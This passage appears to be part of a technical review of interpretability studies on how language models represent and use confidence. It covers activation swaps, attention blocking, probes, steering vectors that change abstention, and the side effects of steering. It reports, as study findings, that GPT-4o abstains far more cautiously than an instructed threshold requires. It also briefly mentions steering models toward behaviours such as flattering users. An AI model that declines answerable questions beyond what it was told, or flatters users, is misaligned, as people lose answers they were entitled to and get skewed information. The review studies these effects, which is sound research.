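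### Swapping activations between questions

To test this, the researchers copied post-answer activations between questions. They inserted activations from both high-confidence and low-confidence donors into 400 high-confidence trials and 400 low-confidence trials. Some low-confidence trials appeared more than once because only 221 were available. Donors and recipients had questions and answers of similar length.

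Every swap brings in information from a different question, so some disruption is likely whatever the donor's confidence. Swaps between trials with equal confidence provide a baseline for that disruption. Relative to this baseline, low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence recipients. The effects peaked at layer 26 and did not occur at the next token.

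Activations from high-confidence trials raised the rating on low-confidence trials, even though they came from unrelated questions. This is the study's best evidence against the idea that the position stores only the answer's content. Suppose a low-confidence trial asks for the capital of a small country, and the donor activation contains only the name of a famous novelist. If later layers computed the rating by comparing that name with the question, the mismatch should produce a low rating. The increase suggests that the activation already contains a finished assessment, rather than an answer that later layers still have to evaluate.

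Kumaran and colleagues go further and conclude that the swap rules out content features that merely correlate with confidence. The experiment does not establish this, because high-confidence donors probably had more famous subjects than low-confidence donors. If the position recorded only the subject's familiarity, and later layers used that to choose a rating, the swaps would produce the same results. The controls would not reveal this, because donors and recipients with the same confidence would usually have similarly familiar subjects. A better test would swap activations between different answers to one question, or between questions about equally famous subjects.

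### Tracing the route

Models move information between token positions through a mechanism called attention. An experimenter can block this flow between two positions by setting the attention from one to the other to zero, then check whether the model's confidence rating changes.

Kumaran's team first stopped the final token from attending directly to the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked the unimportant token after the newline. The final token therefore does not seem to compute confidence directly from the question and answer. But blocking its access to the post-answer position also had no effect. The researchers suspected that information was travelling through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between.

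They therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the final token from reading the post-answer position changed up to about 21% of ratings, peaking at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the post-answer position from reading the answer changed about 20% of ratings, peaking at layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the post-answer position and then to the final token.

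Further tests with the long prompt show how much the model depends on that route:

| Route blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| No later token can read the answer | 70% |
| Only the post-answer position can read the answer | 40% |
| No later token can read the post-answer position | 20% |

The post-answer position passes on much of the information, since giving it sole access to the answer prevented many of the rating changes. But most ratings stayed the same when later tokens could not attend to that position, so information also reaches the rating by other routes. Some may run through the instruction tokens, which come after the answer and can attend to it directly. The experiments are therefore evidence against confidence being computed entirely at the final token, but the computation could still begin when the instructions mention confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call storage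 the dominant mechanism but not the only one, and the blocking results are better evidence that other mechanisms exist than that storage is dominant.

### What the signal adds to log-probabilities

The researchers tested whether the stored signal just summarises the probabilities of the answer tokens by trying to predict stated confidence from six measures of those probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activation at the post-answer position explained a further 38%.

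The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering and patching at this position worked best. It therefore measures what a probe can read at the position, which is not necessarily what the model uses there. In the same study, probes could also decode confidence at several places where steering had no effect, as one would expect from Elazar's work on amnesic probing.

The six measures also don't fully capture first-order confidence, since they can be low just because one answer has several wordings. Agreement among sampled answers avoids that problem and might account for some of the 38%.

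The researchers' second argument against a first-order explanation is that stated confidence did not change when they intervened at the token just before the answer, from which the model produces the answer's first word. But that token directly determines only the first word's probability. The model could still assess the answer from later tokens, so this result is weaker evidence than the swaps.

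### Other models and an independent study

Kumaran's team found similar patching results with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from a different company. They also tested Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the post-answer position still affected its reported confidence, but ablating that position had no effect. Probes could read about as much confidence information from the last token of the written reasoning as from the post-answer position, so the model may have retrieved it from there instead. In Magistral and on the multiple-choice questions, most of the swap effect came from high-confidence donors raising low ratings. Ratings were mostly high in both cases, which may have left too few low-confidence trials to test the other direction fairly.

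The closest independent evidence comes from *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which studied two models with about three billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the prompt with the correct answer in its place. They looked for the parts of the network that made the model more likely to give high numbers than low ones.

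They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that increased this preference at the final token. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference by 74–79%. They identified the components using cases in which the model reported high confidence in its own wrong answer and much lower confidence in the correct answer when it was substituted. In those cases the rating depended on how plausible the answer was to the model, not on whether it was true, which is how a confidence signal should behave when the model is mistaken.

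Zhao and colleagues tested individual components only at the final token, so they would not have found a signal stored earlier, and their study does not replicate the storage result. Their findings fit the later part of Kumaran's account, in which the model turns information about the answer into a rating at the final token, but would fit equally well if the model computed its confidence when asked.

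### Does the model use the same signal to catch its errors?

If the post-answer position holds an assessment of the answer, the model might use it for more than ratings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, with "Y" or "N" as the only permitted replies. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with a quantity called *d-prime*:

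$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

$H$ is the share of correct answers that the model marks "Y", $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it marks "Y", and $z$ converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A model that marks both kinds "Y" equally often has a $d'$ of 0. A general tendency to mark answers "Y" can inflate the percentage of correct judgments, but it does not inflate $d'$. Gemma had this tendency strongly. Over the full set of questions, it marked "Y" on 98% of its correct answers but also on 68% of its wrong ones, for a $d'$ of 1.67.

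The researchers ran their interventions on 1,000 questions, where $d'$ was somewhat lower to begin with:

| Intervention | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| **Patching** | |
| None | 1.17 |
| Answer tokens replaced with averages | 0.09 |
| Same, with the post-answer position restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Same, with the last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Same, with the token after the newline restored | No recovery |
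| **Ablation at layer 27** | |
| None | 1.20 |
| Post-answer position | Within about 0.06 of 1.20 |
| Last answer token | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Restoring the activation at the post-answer position recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity, so that activation is sufficient for most of the model's ability to catch errors. It isn't necessary, because ablating that position alone had no detectable effect at any layer. But when the last answer token had already been ablated, ablating the post-answer position as well reduced $d'$ from 0.82 to 0.31, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping information.

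It is less clear what the two positions share. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of the answer, but both positions could instead hold a copy of the answer itself. The error-detection study did not include swaps between questions, so the main evidence against this simpler explanation comes from the earlier study of ratings.

The results in Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern, except that replacing the answer with averages reduced $d'$ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen retained more than half of its apparent ability to catch errors even though it had no answer to evaluate. The researchers suggest that it could probably still judge difficulty from the question alone, since a model can appear to recognise its mistakes just by outputting "N" for hard questions. The same corruption left Gemma with almost no sensitivity, so difficulty alone explains much less of its performance.

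Probes gave further evidence that the signal does not simply measure question difficulty. In Gemma, a probe at the post-answer position predicted the model's "Y" or "N" reply with an AUROC of 0.99, before the model had reached the request to check its answer. Among wrong answers alone, the AUROC was 0.96. Word choice and length predicted the reply poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56. The direction the probe used was almost perpendicular to one that predicted how often the model answered the question correctly over 20 attempts.

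However, the probes did not meet the invariance criterion. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.59 on a task in which the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A probe trained on that task reached 0.87 on it and, surprisingly, 0.93 on trivia. The model may share part of an error signal between the two tasks, but a probe trained on one does not reliably find it in the other.

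### A second evaluation or a better first estimate?

Both teams led by Kumaran interpret the post-answer signal as second-order confidence, because a first-order system has no separate signal it could use to reject its own best answer. They also found that log-probabilities hardly predicted which of its own wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC about 0.5), while stated confidence did better (about 0.7).

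A simpler explanation is that by the time the model reaches the newline, it has processed the question and the complete answer together through many layers. It may retrieve facts that it missed while choosing the first word, and so better estimate how well the answer fits the question. This would not require it to evaluate its own earlier decision.

In people, this corresponds to the intermediate case that Fleming and Daw describe, in which new evidence adds to the old after the choice:

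$$X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}.$$

In their motion task with a noise variance of 1, a first sample of 0.4 leads the person to answer "right" with 69% confidence. If an independent second sample is −1.2, the total is −0.8, and confidence in "right" falls to 17%. The person has detected a probable error just by adding up evidence about the world, whereas in the full second-order model they would also treat their own response as evidence.

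One of the Kumaran experiments fits the simpler explanation. The researchers asked Gemma to check wrong answers that it had not written, which the prompt attributed to "the candidate". Its $d'$ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for absurd ones, compared with 1.78 for its own answers to the same questions. A general ability to judge whether an answer fits a question would be enough to produce these results. The model's own errors are, by selection, ones it found plausible, so the lower score on its own answers doesn't show that it is worse at judging itself. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers would need to attribute the same answer to the model in one prompt and to someone else in another. Earlier work cited by Kumaran and colleagues gives some reason to expect a difference, because it found that choosing an answer inflated a model's confidence in it.

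First-order signals in language models can also behave much like confidence in animals. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options, such as which of two patches had higher contrast, and measured the gap between the scores (logits) the models gave the two answers. As the task became easier, the gap usually grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong, as the waiting times of Lak's rats did. The same pattern appeared when models judged from memory which of two cities had more people. But Fleming and Daw had shown that first-order, post-choice and second-order systems can all produce this pattern, so it does not show which kind a model has. Kumaran and colleagues accept that a second evaluation may exist alongside the first-order signal.

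People seem to detect their own errors through both continued processing of the original decision and input from a separate monitoring system. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people who had to press a button for most words on a screen but not for others, and to press a second button if they noticed a mistaken press. A signal that builds up before a choice kept building after reported errors but not, on average, after correct presses or unnoticed errors. People typically reported an error more than half a second after the word had disappeared, so they were not relying on new visual input. Activity linked to the medial frontal cortex, which helps to monitor performance, also predicted whether and how quickly people noticed their errors.

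More recent evidence complicates both explanations of the signal in language models. If the later processing produces a better estimate of correctness, stated confidence should contain information about correctness that log-probabilities lack. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on multiple-choice questions by removing the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could predict. The remainder distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49 across eight model-dataset combinations. It did predict whether the model would keep its answer when later given the option to withdraw it.

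This was a demanding comparison, because on multiple-choice questions the log-probabilities cover every available answer. On open trivia questions they cover only the words the model wrote, which leaves more room for a later evaluation to help. Even there, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than its average log-probability (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The 38% of variance beyond log-probabilities is therefore informative about the confidence the model will state, but not necessarily about whether its answer is correct.

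Kumaran suggests that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer, and still counts this readiness as a form of confidence. But readiness can depend on more than how likely the model estimates the answer is to be correct. A model trained to be cautious about medicine might be less ready to commit to a medical answer than to a historical one, even if it estimated that both were equally likely to be correct. Changing that readiness would change the confidence it reports without changing its estimate.

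## Does changing the internal signal change whether a model answers?

A model could learn to give sensible confidence ratings that are unrelated to what it does next. If it represents its own uncertainty, though, that uncertainty should also guide its decisions, for example by leading it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Researchers can ask a language model for both a rating and a decision, whereas monkeys and rats reveal their confidence only through such decisions. A decision to decline is still output text, and a model could have learned to decline certain topics. But researchers can offer the choice without asking for a rating, then check whether separately measured confidence predicts the model's choice.

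Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested in four phases whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They measured models' confidence on 1,000 trivia questions, gave the models an option to abstain, steered one model while it chose whether to answer, and finally told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

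### An option to abstain

Each question in the first phase had four numbered options, with one correct answer and three wrong ones of decreasing plausibility. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The models replied with a single digit, and the researchers took log-probability confidence from the probability of that digit.

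These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the model's score $z_i$ for each option by a constant $\tau$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$C_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

They used 1,000 other questions to find the $\tau$ that brought confidence closest to accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 4.1. If a model had only two options and their scores differed by 4.1, dividing the scores by this $\tau$ would lower its confidence in the higher-scoring option from 98% to 73%. The ranking of the options stays the same.

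In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, so it was somewhat more likely to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong.

The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. A model could therefore have abstained because it judged every option to be wrong, rather than because it was unsure which one was right. In his later study of commitment, Kumaran removed the warning. On a larger set of similar questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72% to 35%, but all four non-reasoning models still abstained more often on questions they had got wrong. The warning therefore affects how often a model abstains but doesn't account for this pattern.

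### The implicit threshold

To find out what predicted abstention, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D).$$

$C$ is the model's calibrated confidence in the answer it chose in the first phase, before it had any option to abstain. $D$ measures how easy the question is, as the share of 20 GPT-4o attempts that were correct when the options appeared in different orders. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time:

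$$C^* = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}.$$

With confidence as the only predictor, the fit for GPT-4o gives $\beta_0 = 2.746$ and $\beta_C = -4.871$. The predicted abstention rate is 69% at 40% confidence and 24% at 80% confidence. Abstention falls gradually as confidence rises, so "threshold" here means the middle of that decline.

The paper reports a threshold of about 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients above give $2.746/4.871$, or 56%. The higher figure matches a larger regression that also includes question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text and a numerical summary of the question's wording. The threshold depends heavily on which of these other predictors the regression includes. The slope shows whether abstention follows confidence, and it changes less, from −4.9 in the smaller regression to −5.3 in the larger one.

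Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the alternatives. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate, confidence alone scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the summary of wording and 0.005 for the Wikipedia measure. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o simply abstained on questions that are hard for everyone.

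It is weaker evidence against familiarity, which was also the problem in the novelist example. The summary of wording kept only 23% of the variation in the original, the Wikipedia search found nothing for about a third of the questions, and the researchers did not measure how famous each subject was. Even with every predictor included, the fit was only 0.139, so most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

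The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence. Stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. The two signals together predicted abstention better than either did alone, which suggests that the decision to abstain draws on more than the probabilities of the four answers.

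### Steering the decision

The third phase required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They built a steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each question, they calculated the margin between its most probable answer and abstention:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_5.$$

The researchers computed a vector by averaging the activations for 25 questions with large margins and subtracting the average for 25 with small margins. They also balanced the digits the model had chosen so that the vector would not favour any of the four answers.

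For 500 other questions, they added this vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its digit. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over separate interventions at layers 30 to 40. The vector was at most 6% as long as a typical activation.

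A model can answer more questions either because it requires less confidence or because the intervention has disrupted its knowledge. The accuracy figures help to separate these possibilities:

| Per 1,000 questions | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 335 | 930 | 595 |
| Correct | 198 (59.2%) | 499 (53.7%) | 301 |

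About 51% of the additional answers were correct, assuming the model gave the same answers to the 335 questions in both conditions. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right. In the first phase, when Gemma had to answer every question, it got 55.1% right, close to its accuracy under the strongest high-confidence steering. Steering therefore did little damage to the model's knowledge of the answers.

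The extra answers were also less accurate than the original ones, as expected if steering lowered the confidence threshold for answering. But the difference was small. On the full set of 1,000 questions, unsteered Gemma gave 416 correct answers and 312 wrong ones, an accuracy of 57%. Steering the model to answer fewer than half as many questions raised accuracy only to 59%.

Gemma's calibrated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a rough estimate is that answering only the third of questions with the highest confidence could have raised accuracy to about 67%. The steered model was much less selective than that. Steering may have moved a threshold on some noisier signal, or it may have made abstention more likely on nearly every question regardless of confidence.

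### A push towards option 5?

The researchers made the vector using the margin $m$, which includes the probability of option 5. This is a reason to suspect the second explanation, since the vector may directly push the model toward or away from that option. If so, the experiment is partly circular, because the researchers found a direction that distinguishes questions where the model nearly abstained, then showed that moving along it changes how often the model abstains.

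The large-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 and an average abstention probability of 0.12, while the small-margin questions had 0.29 and 0.27. The average margins (confidence minus abstention probability) were therefore 0.52 and 0.02. Of this 0.50 difference, 0.35 came from confidence and 0.15 from abstention. The vector reflects a large difference in confidence, but it could have changed behaviour through the smaller difference in abstention probability.

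Kumaran and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to act on confidence as the model uses it when abstention is available. Researchers usually make a steering vector in the same context in which they apply it, because a model may represent the same property differently elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues also note that steering worked best around layer 31, halfway through the network, which suggests that it acted on something the model computes before its final output scores. But an intention to abstain could also form in the middle layers.

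Neither the paper nor its supplement reports steering with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how many of them, if any, would also move abstention by 60 percentage points. This control is needed even though the two directions had opposite effects, because almost any vector that slightly raises the score of option 5 will lower it when reversed. Even if no random vector had so large an effect, the circularity would remain, because a vector that encoded only "choose option 5" would also move abstention more than random ones.

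### What the mediation analysis measures

The researchers tried to establish how steering worked with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They considered two routes. Steering might change the model's confidence, or it might change the rule by which the model turns confidence into a decision. They measured the change in confidence as

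$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - \Delta C_5,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the same question without steering. For the decision rule, they fitted curves relating the highest confidence in a real answer to the probability of abstention, with and without steering. The difference between the curves on a given question is $M_2$. They then fitted

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2,$$

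where $X$ is the strength of steering, positive towards high confidence.

Each unit of steering increased $M_1$ by about 0.11, and each unit of $M_1$ changed the log-odds of abstention by −5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an effect of −0.55 through confidence. The total effect was −0.82, so the researchers attribute 67% of it to changes in confidence. They attribute another 26% (−0.22) to changes in the decision rule.

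These two percentages are not shares of a whole, because a direct effect of −0.32 remained, equal to 39% of the total, which brings the sum to about 133%. The researchers acknowledge that effects need not add up in a logistic model, but a reader could easily take the two percentages to mean that only 7% was left to explain.

A more serious problem is that $M_1$ is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable digit, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than each of the four answers. That happens exactly when the margin $m$ is below zero, and $M_1$ is the change in that margin. Without steering, the average confidence in the leading answer was 0.37 and the average probability of abstention was 0.25. Any intervention that lowers the margin by more than 0.12, by whatever means, makes the model abstain on a question with those values.

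Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 37%, 15%, 13% and 10%, leaving 25% for option 5. An intervention then halves the probability of option 5 and does nothing else, so the freed 12.5 points spread over the four answers in proportion. The leading answer rises to 43%, and $M_1$ is 0.19. The analysis would count this as a large increase in confidence, even though the leading answer's share of the probability on the four answers stays at 49%, so the model has not become any more confident that this answer is better than the others.

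In the supplement, Kumaran and colleagues repeat the analysis with question difficulty as an additional variable, and the share attributed to confidence stays at about 71%. This makes it less likely that easy questions produced the result, but it doesn't address the overlap between $M_1$ and abstention. A fairer test would rescale the four answers to exclude option 5 and check whether steering still changes confidence in the leading answer. They used this rescaling to compare the first and second phases, so they could also apply it to the steered runs.

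### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the activations. They told the models to privately estimate the probability that their answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and to answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold $T$. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

They again predicted abstention from first-phase confidence, because fourth-phase confidence already reflected the instruction. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a statistical model that contained only the instructed threshold improved the fit from 0.105 to 0.241. Confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size, while difficulty had almost no effect.

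The coefficients also show how closely each model followed the instruction. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time was

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a value of 80%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. It also reacted to a change in its own confidence 1.8 times as strongly as to an equal change in the instructed threshold.

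| Model | Abstention in the second phase | Implicit threshold in the second phase | Weight of confidence relative to instructed threshold | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |

Only DeepSeek came close to the instructed rule. With the original prompt, Gemma rarely abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This choice could exaggerate how well Gemma follows thresholds in general. Even with the chosen prompt, adding confidence improved the fit for Gemma only from 0.342 to 0.368.

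In the fourth phase, the models combined a graded signal with whatever threshold the prompt gave, which makes it less plausible that they were following a fixed habit of declining certain topics. But this phase does not show what the signal is. A model would behave in much the same way if it scored how familiar each question's subject was and compared that score with the threshold.

### Vectors made without an abstention option

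The circularity objection is much weaker if a steering vector comes from a task where the model cannot abstain. Kumaran built such a vector for Gemma 4 31B. He recorded activations at the post-answer position, using a prompt that did not mention abstention. He then subtracted the average activation for the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from the average for the 100 with the highest, and removed the part that this vector shared with a similar one for log-probability confidence.

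Later, a separate prompt asked the model whether to show its answer to a user (A) or abstain (B). Adding the low-confidence version of the vector at the end of this prompt increased abstention. The high-confidence version reduced abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The vector could not have encoded "choose option 5", since neither prompt had that option. The part of the vector specific to log-probability confidence also changed abstention.

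This improves on the earlier design, but the study describes no random-direction control either. The vector was about 12% as long as a typical activation, twice the maximum in the Gemma 3 experiment. Kumaran chose this strength because it was the smallest that reliably changed behaviour. He did not repeat the test in Gemma 3 because the vectors for stated confidence and log-probability confidence were too similar there to separate cleanly.

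The vector may not represent an estimate of correctness, even if it avoids circularity. A probe just after the model's answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66, and the two probes used almost perpendicular directions. This fits Kumaran's view that the position mainly records readiness to commit to an answer, and his steering may have changed that readiness.

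*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used a different measure, the uncertainty in the model's scores for the answer options on factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that varied with this uncertainty, then tested the same directions when the model stated its confidence and when it could delegate a question instead of answering it.

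The directions transferred across datasets and to both new situations, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. This answers the narrow form of the circularity objection, because the researchers defined the directions by uncertainty among answers, not by closeness to abstaining. We would not expect a direction that meant only "choose the last option" to track that uncertainty or transfer to stated confidence.

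The paper also reports that the directions became connected with abstention-related output. This is expected if the model uses the signal, because an uncertainty signal that causes a model to delegate must eventually favour the words for delegating. But the connection means that steering could act directly on those words without changing how uncertain the model is, so a broader form of the objection remains. Transfer between factual datasets does not rule out that the directions track familiarity rather than uncertainty.

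Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects than steering along them. The paper concludes that they are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary. Redundancy would explain the weaker effects, as it might for Gemma's confidence ratings and error detection. Alternatively, the model may normally rely on something else when deciding whether to delegate, even though steering along these directions can change its decision.

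Training can also test whether a model's stated confidence and its decisions to answer share a signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to choose between answering and delegating. After this training, the model's stated confidence followed its answer uncertainty more closely, although the training data contained no confidence ratings. The original model already showed some agreement between the two, so the training probably strengthened an existing connection. As with the retrained model of Kadavath and colleagues, however, the result is stronger evidence about what training can connect than about what the original model did.

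### Before or after the answer?

In the four-phase study, steering worked at the last token before the answer. In the earlier study of confidence ratings, intervening at that token did not change the rating, but intervening just after the answer did. Both studies used Gemma 3 27B, so the results seem to conflict.

The difference in tasks explains most of this. In the multiple-choice task, the model has processed every possible answer by the last token of the prompt, where it must either answer or abstain. An intervention at that token therefore acts as the model makes the decision. With open questions, no candidate answer has appeared in the text by the token just before the answer. In the rating experiments, the model could still assess the complete answer at later tokens, regardless of the intervention at the earlier one.

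A control in the four-phase study supports this explanation. Kumaran and colleagues could predict 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% in stated confidence at the last token before the answer, but essentially none of either at the last token of the question, before the options. The signal seems to form once the model has candidate answers to compare.

Models may still assess a question before they have an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success from activations at the end of open questions, where the model was about to reply. In the multiple-choice prompt, the options follow the question, so gathering information at the end of the question is less useful. A model may gather the relevant information wherever it has to respond, in which case confidence would not be tied to a single token position.

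After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, the activations before the answer still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even though these activations came from the first phase, when the model could not abstain. Also accounting for the full set of answer probabilities, question difficulty and the features of the question's text hardly reduced the AUROC. The researchers could not identify what extra information the activations held. It might be a richer form of confidence, or a tendency towards caution that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

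### Writing doubt into a model's reasoning

Researchers can also change the confidence that a model reads in its own text. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model wrote, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct. The analysis covered problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

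Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each failed attempt. It had the correct solution but not the percentages. On a separate set of 100 solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85. Theron checked 30 of the experimental attempts by hand and agreed with the model's choice on 28.

The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 points in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the other models. Among steps at the same point in a solution, stated confidence separated sound reasoning from mistaken reasoning with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.56.

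Theron then replaced both percentages at the first wrong step and let the model continue. The models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the text gave 10% than when it gave 95%. With an explicit instruction to rethink when confidence was low, they corrected themselves up to 38.5% of the time. All four models could therefore act on low confidence written in the text, even though they almost never wrote it themselves when they made a mistake.

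The models also acted on unjustified doubt. Writing 10% after a correct step reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 percentage points, because the models abandoned valid reasoning. Suppose a low percentage fixes 20 of every 100 failing attempts and spoils 20 of every 100 sound ones. Adding the percentage then helps only if more than half of the marked attempts contain an error. That requires a much better error detector than the models' own ratings.

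This experiment shows why a change in behaviour is not enough to establish that a model represents its uncertainty. The experimenter supplied the 10% figure, which contained no information about what the model knew, yet it made the model reconsider. A steering vector could work the same way, by having the same effect inside the model as someone else's doubt. The models' near-constant ratings do not prove that they had no internal sign of their mistakes, since Theron measured only what they wrote. Their activations might have differed at the wrong steps without affecting the ratings, and a probe trained on those steps could test for this.

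## What else does an intervention change?

Theron's models reconsidered their work after reading a low percentage, whether or not the work contained a mistake. A steering vector can also change a model's behavior without acting on any estimate of uncertainty. A vector that makes a model abstain more often may have lowered the model's confidence, but it may instead have damaged its recall, shortened its replies, or pushed its activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces. Silencing part of a brain can mislead experimenters in similar ways, but experimenters can check a language model for each of these problems directly.

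### Unintended routes to the same behaviour

An activation encodes many things besides confidence, so adding a vector to it can disrupt the model's processing in general. If the vector stops the model from retrieving the name of a novel's author, for example, abstaining is appropriate. The model's uncertainty has risen only because the vector removed evidence.

Researchers can look for disruption by testing abilities unrelated to confidence, but these tests can miss damage to abilities they don't cover. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. One set of steering strengths was meant to lower scores by at most three percentage points on any of three tests of knowledge and common sense. At those strengths, accuracy on maths word problems still fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings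 showed a clear drop individually.

Researchers can also reverse the vector, which should have the opposite effect if the vector acts specifically on one behaviour. When Raj let the models write freely, steering them towards hallucination and away from it both raised a judge's hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering that disrupted the models in general would produce that pattern. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a vector that acted directly on the words for abstaining would also pass.

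A confidence vector can also affect abstention through other behaviours that share its direction. A vector computed from averages includes every average difference between the high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If the low-confidence answers were also shorter, steering toward low confidence may make the model terse. That alone could raise abstention, because "I don't know" is a short reply. Researchers can detect this by scoring the steered replies on many other behaviours. They can also compute the vector from answers matched for length and tone.

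Finally, steering can produce activations that the model never produces without it. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by comparing steered activations with ordinary ones. Many studies report only the vector's length relative to a typical activation, which is a poor guide to how much steering disturbs the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a vector 10% as long as a typical activation disturbed the predictions of Gemma 3 12B on unrelated text about 100 times as much as those of a Llama and a Qwen model. In their abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues used vectors up to 6% as long as a typical activation in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family. If the two Gemma models are similarly sensitive, these vectors disturbed the model more than their length suggests.

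### How common are side effects?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model along one behaviour affects related behaviours. They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and disclosing uncertainty, and steered three models along one behaviour at a time. Another language model then scored the replies on all 67, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

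Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The side effects were correlated, and a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

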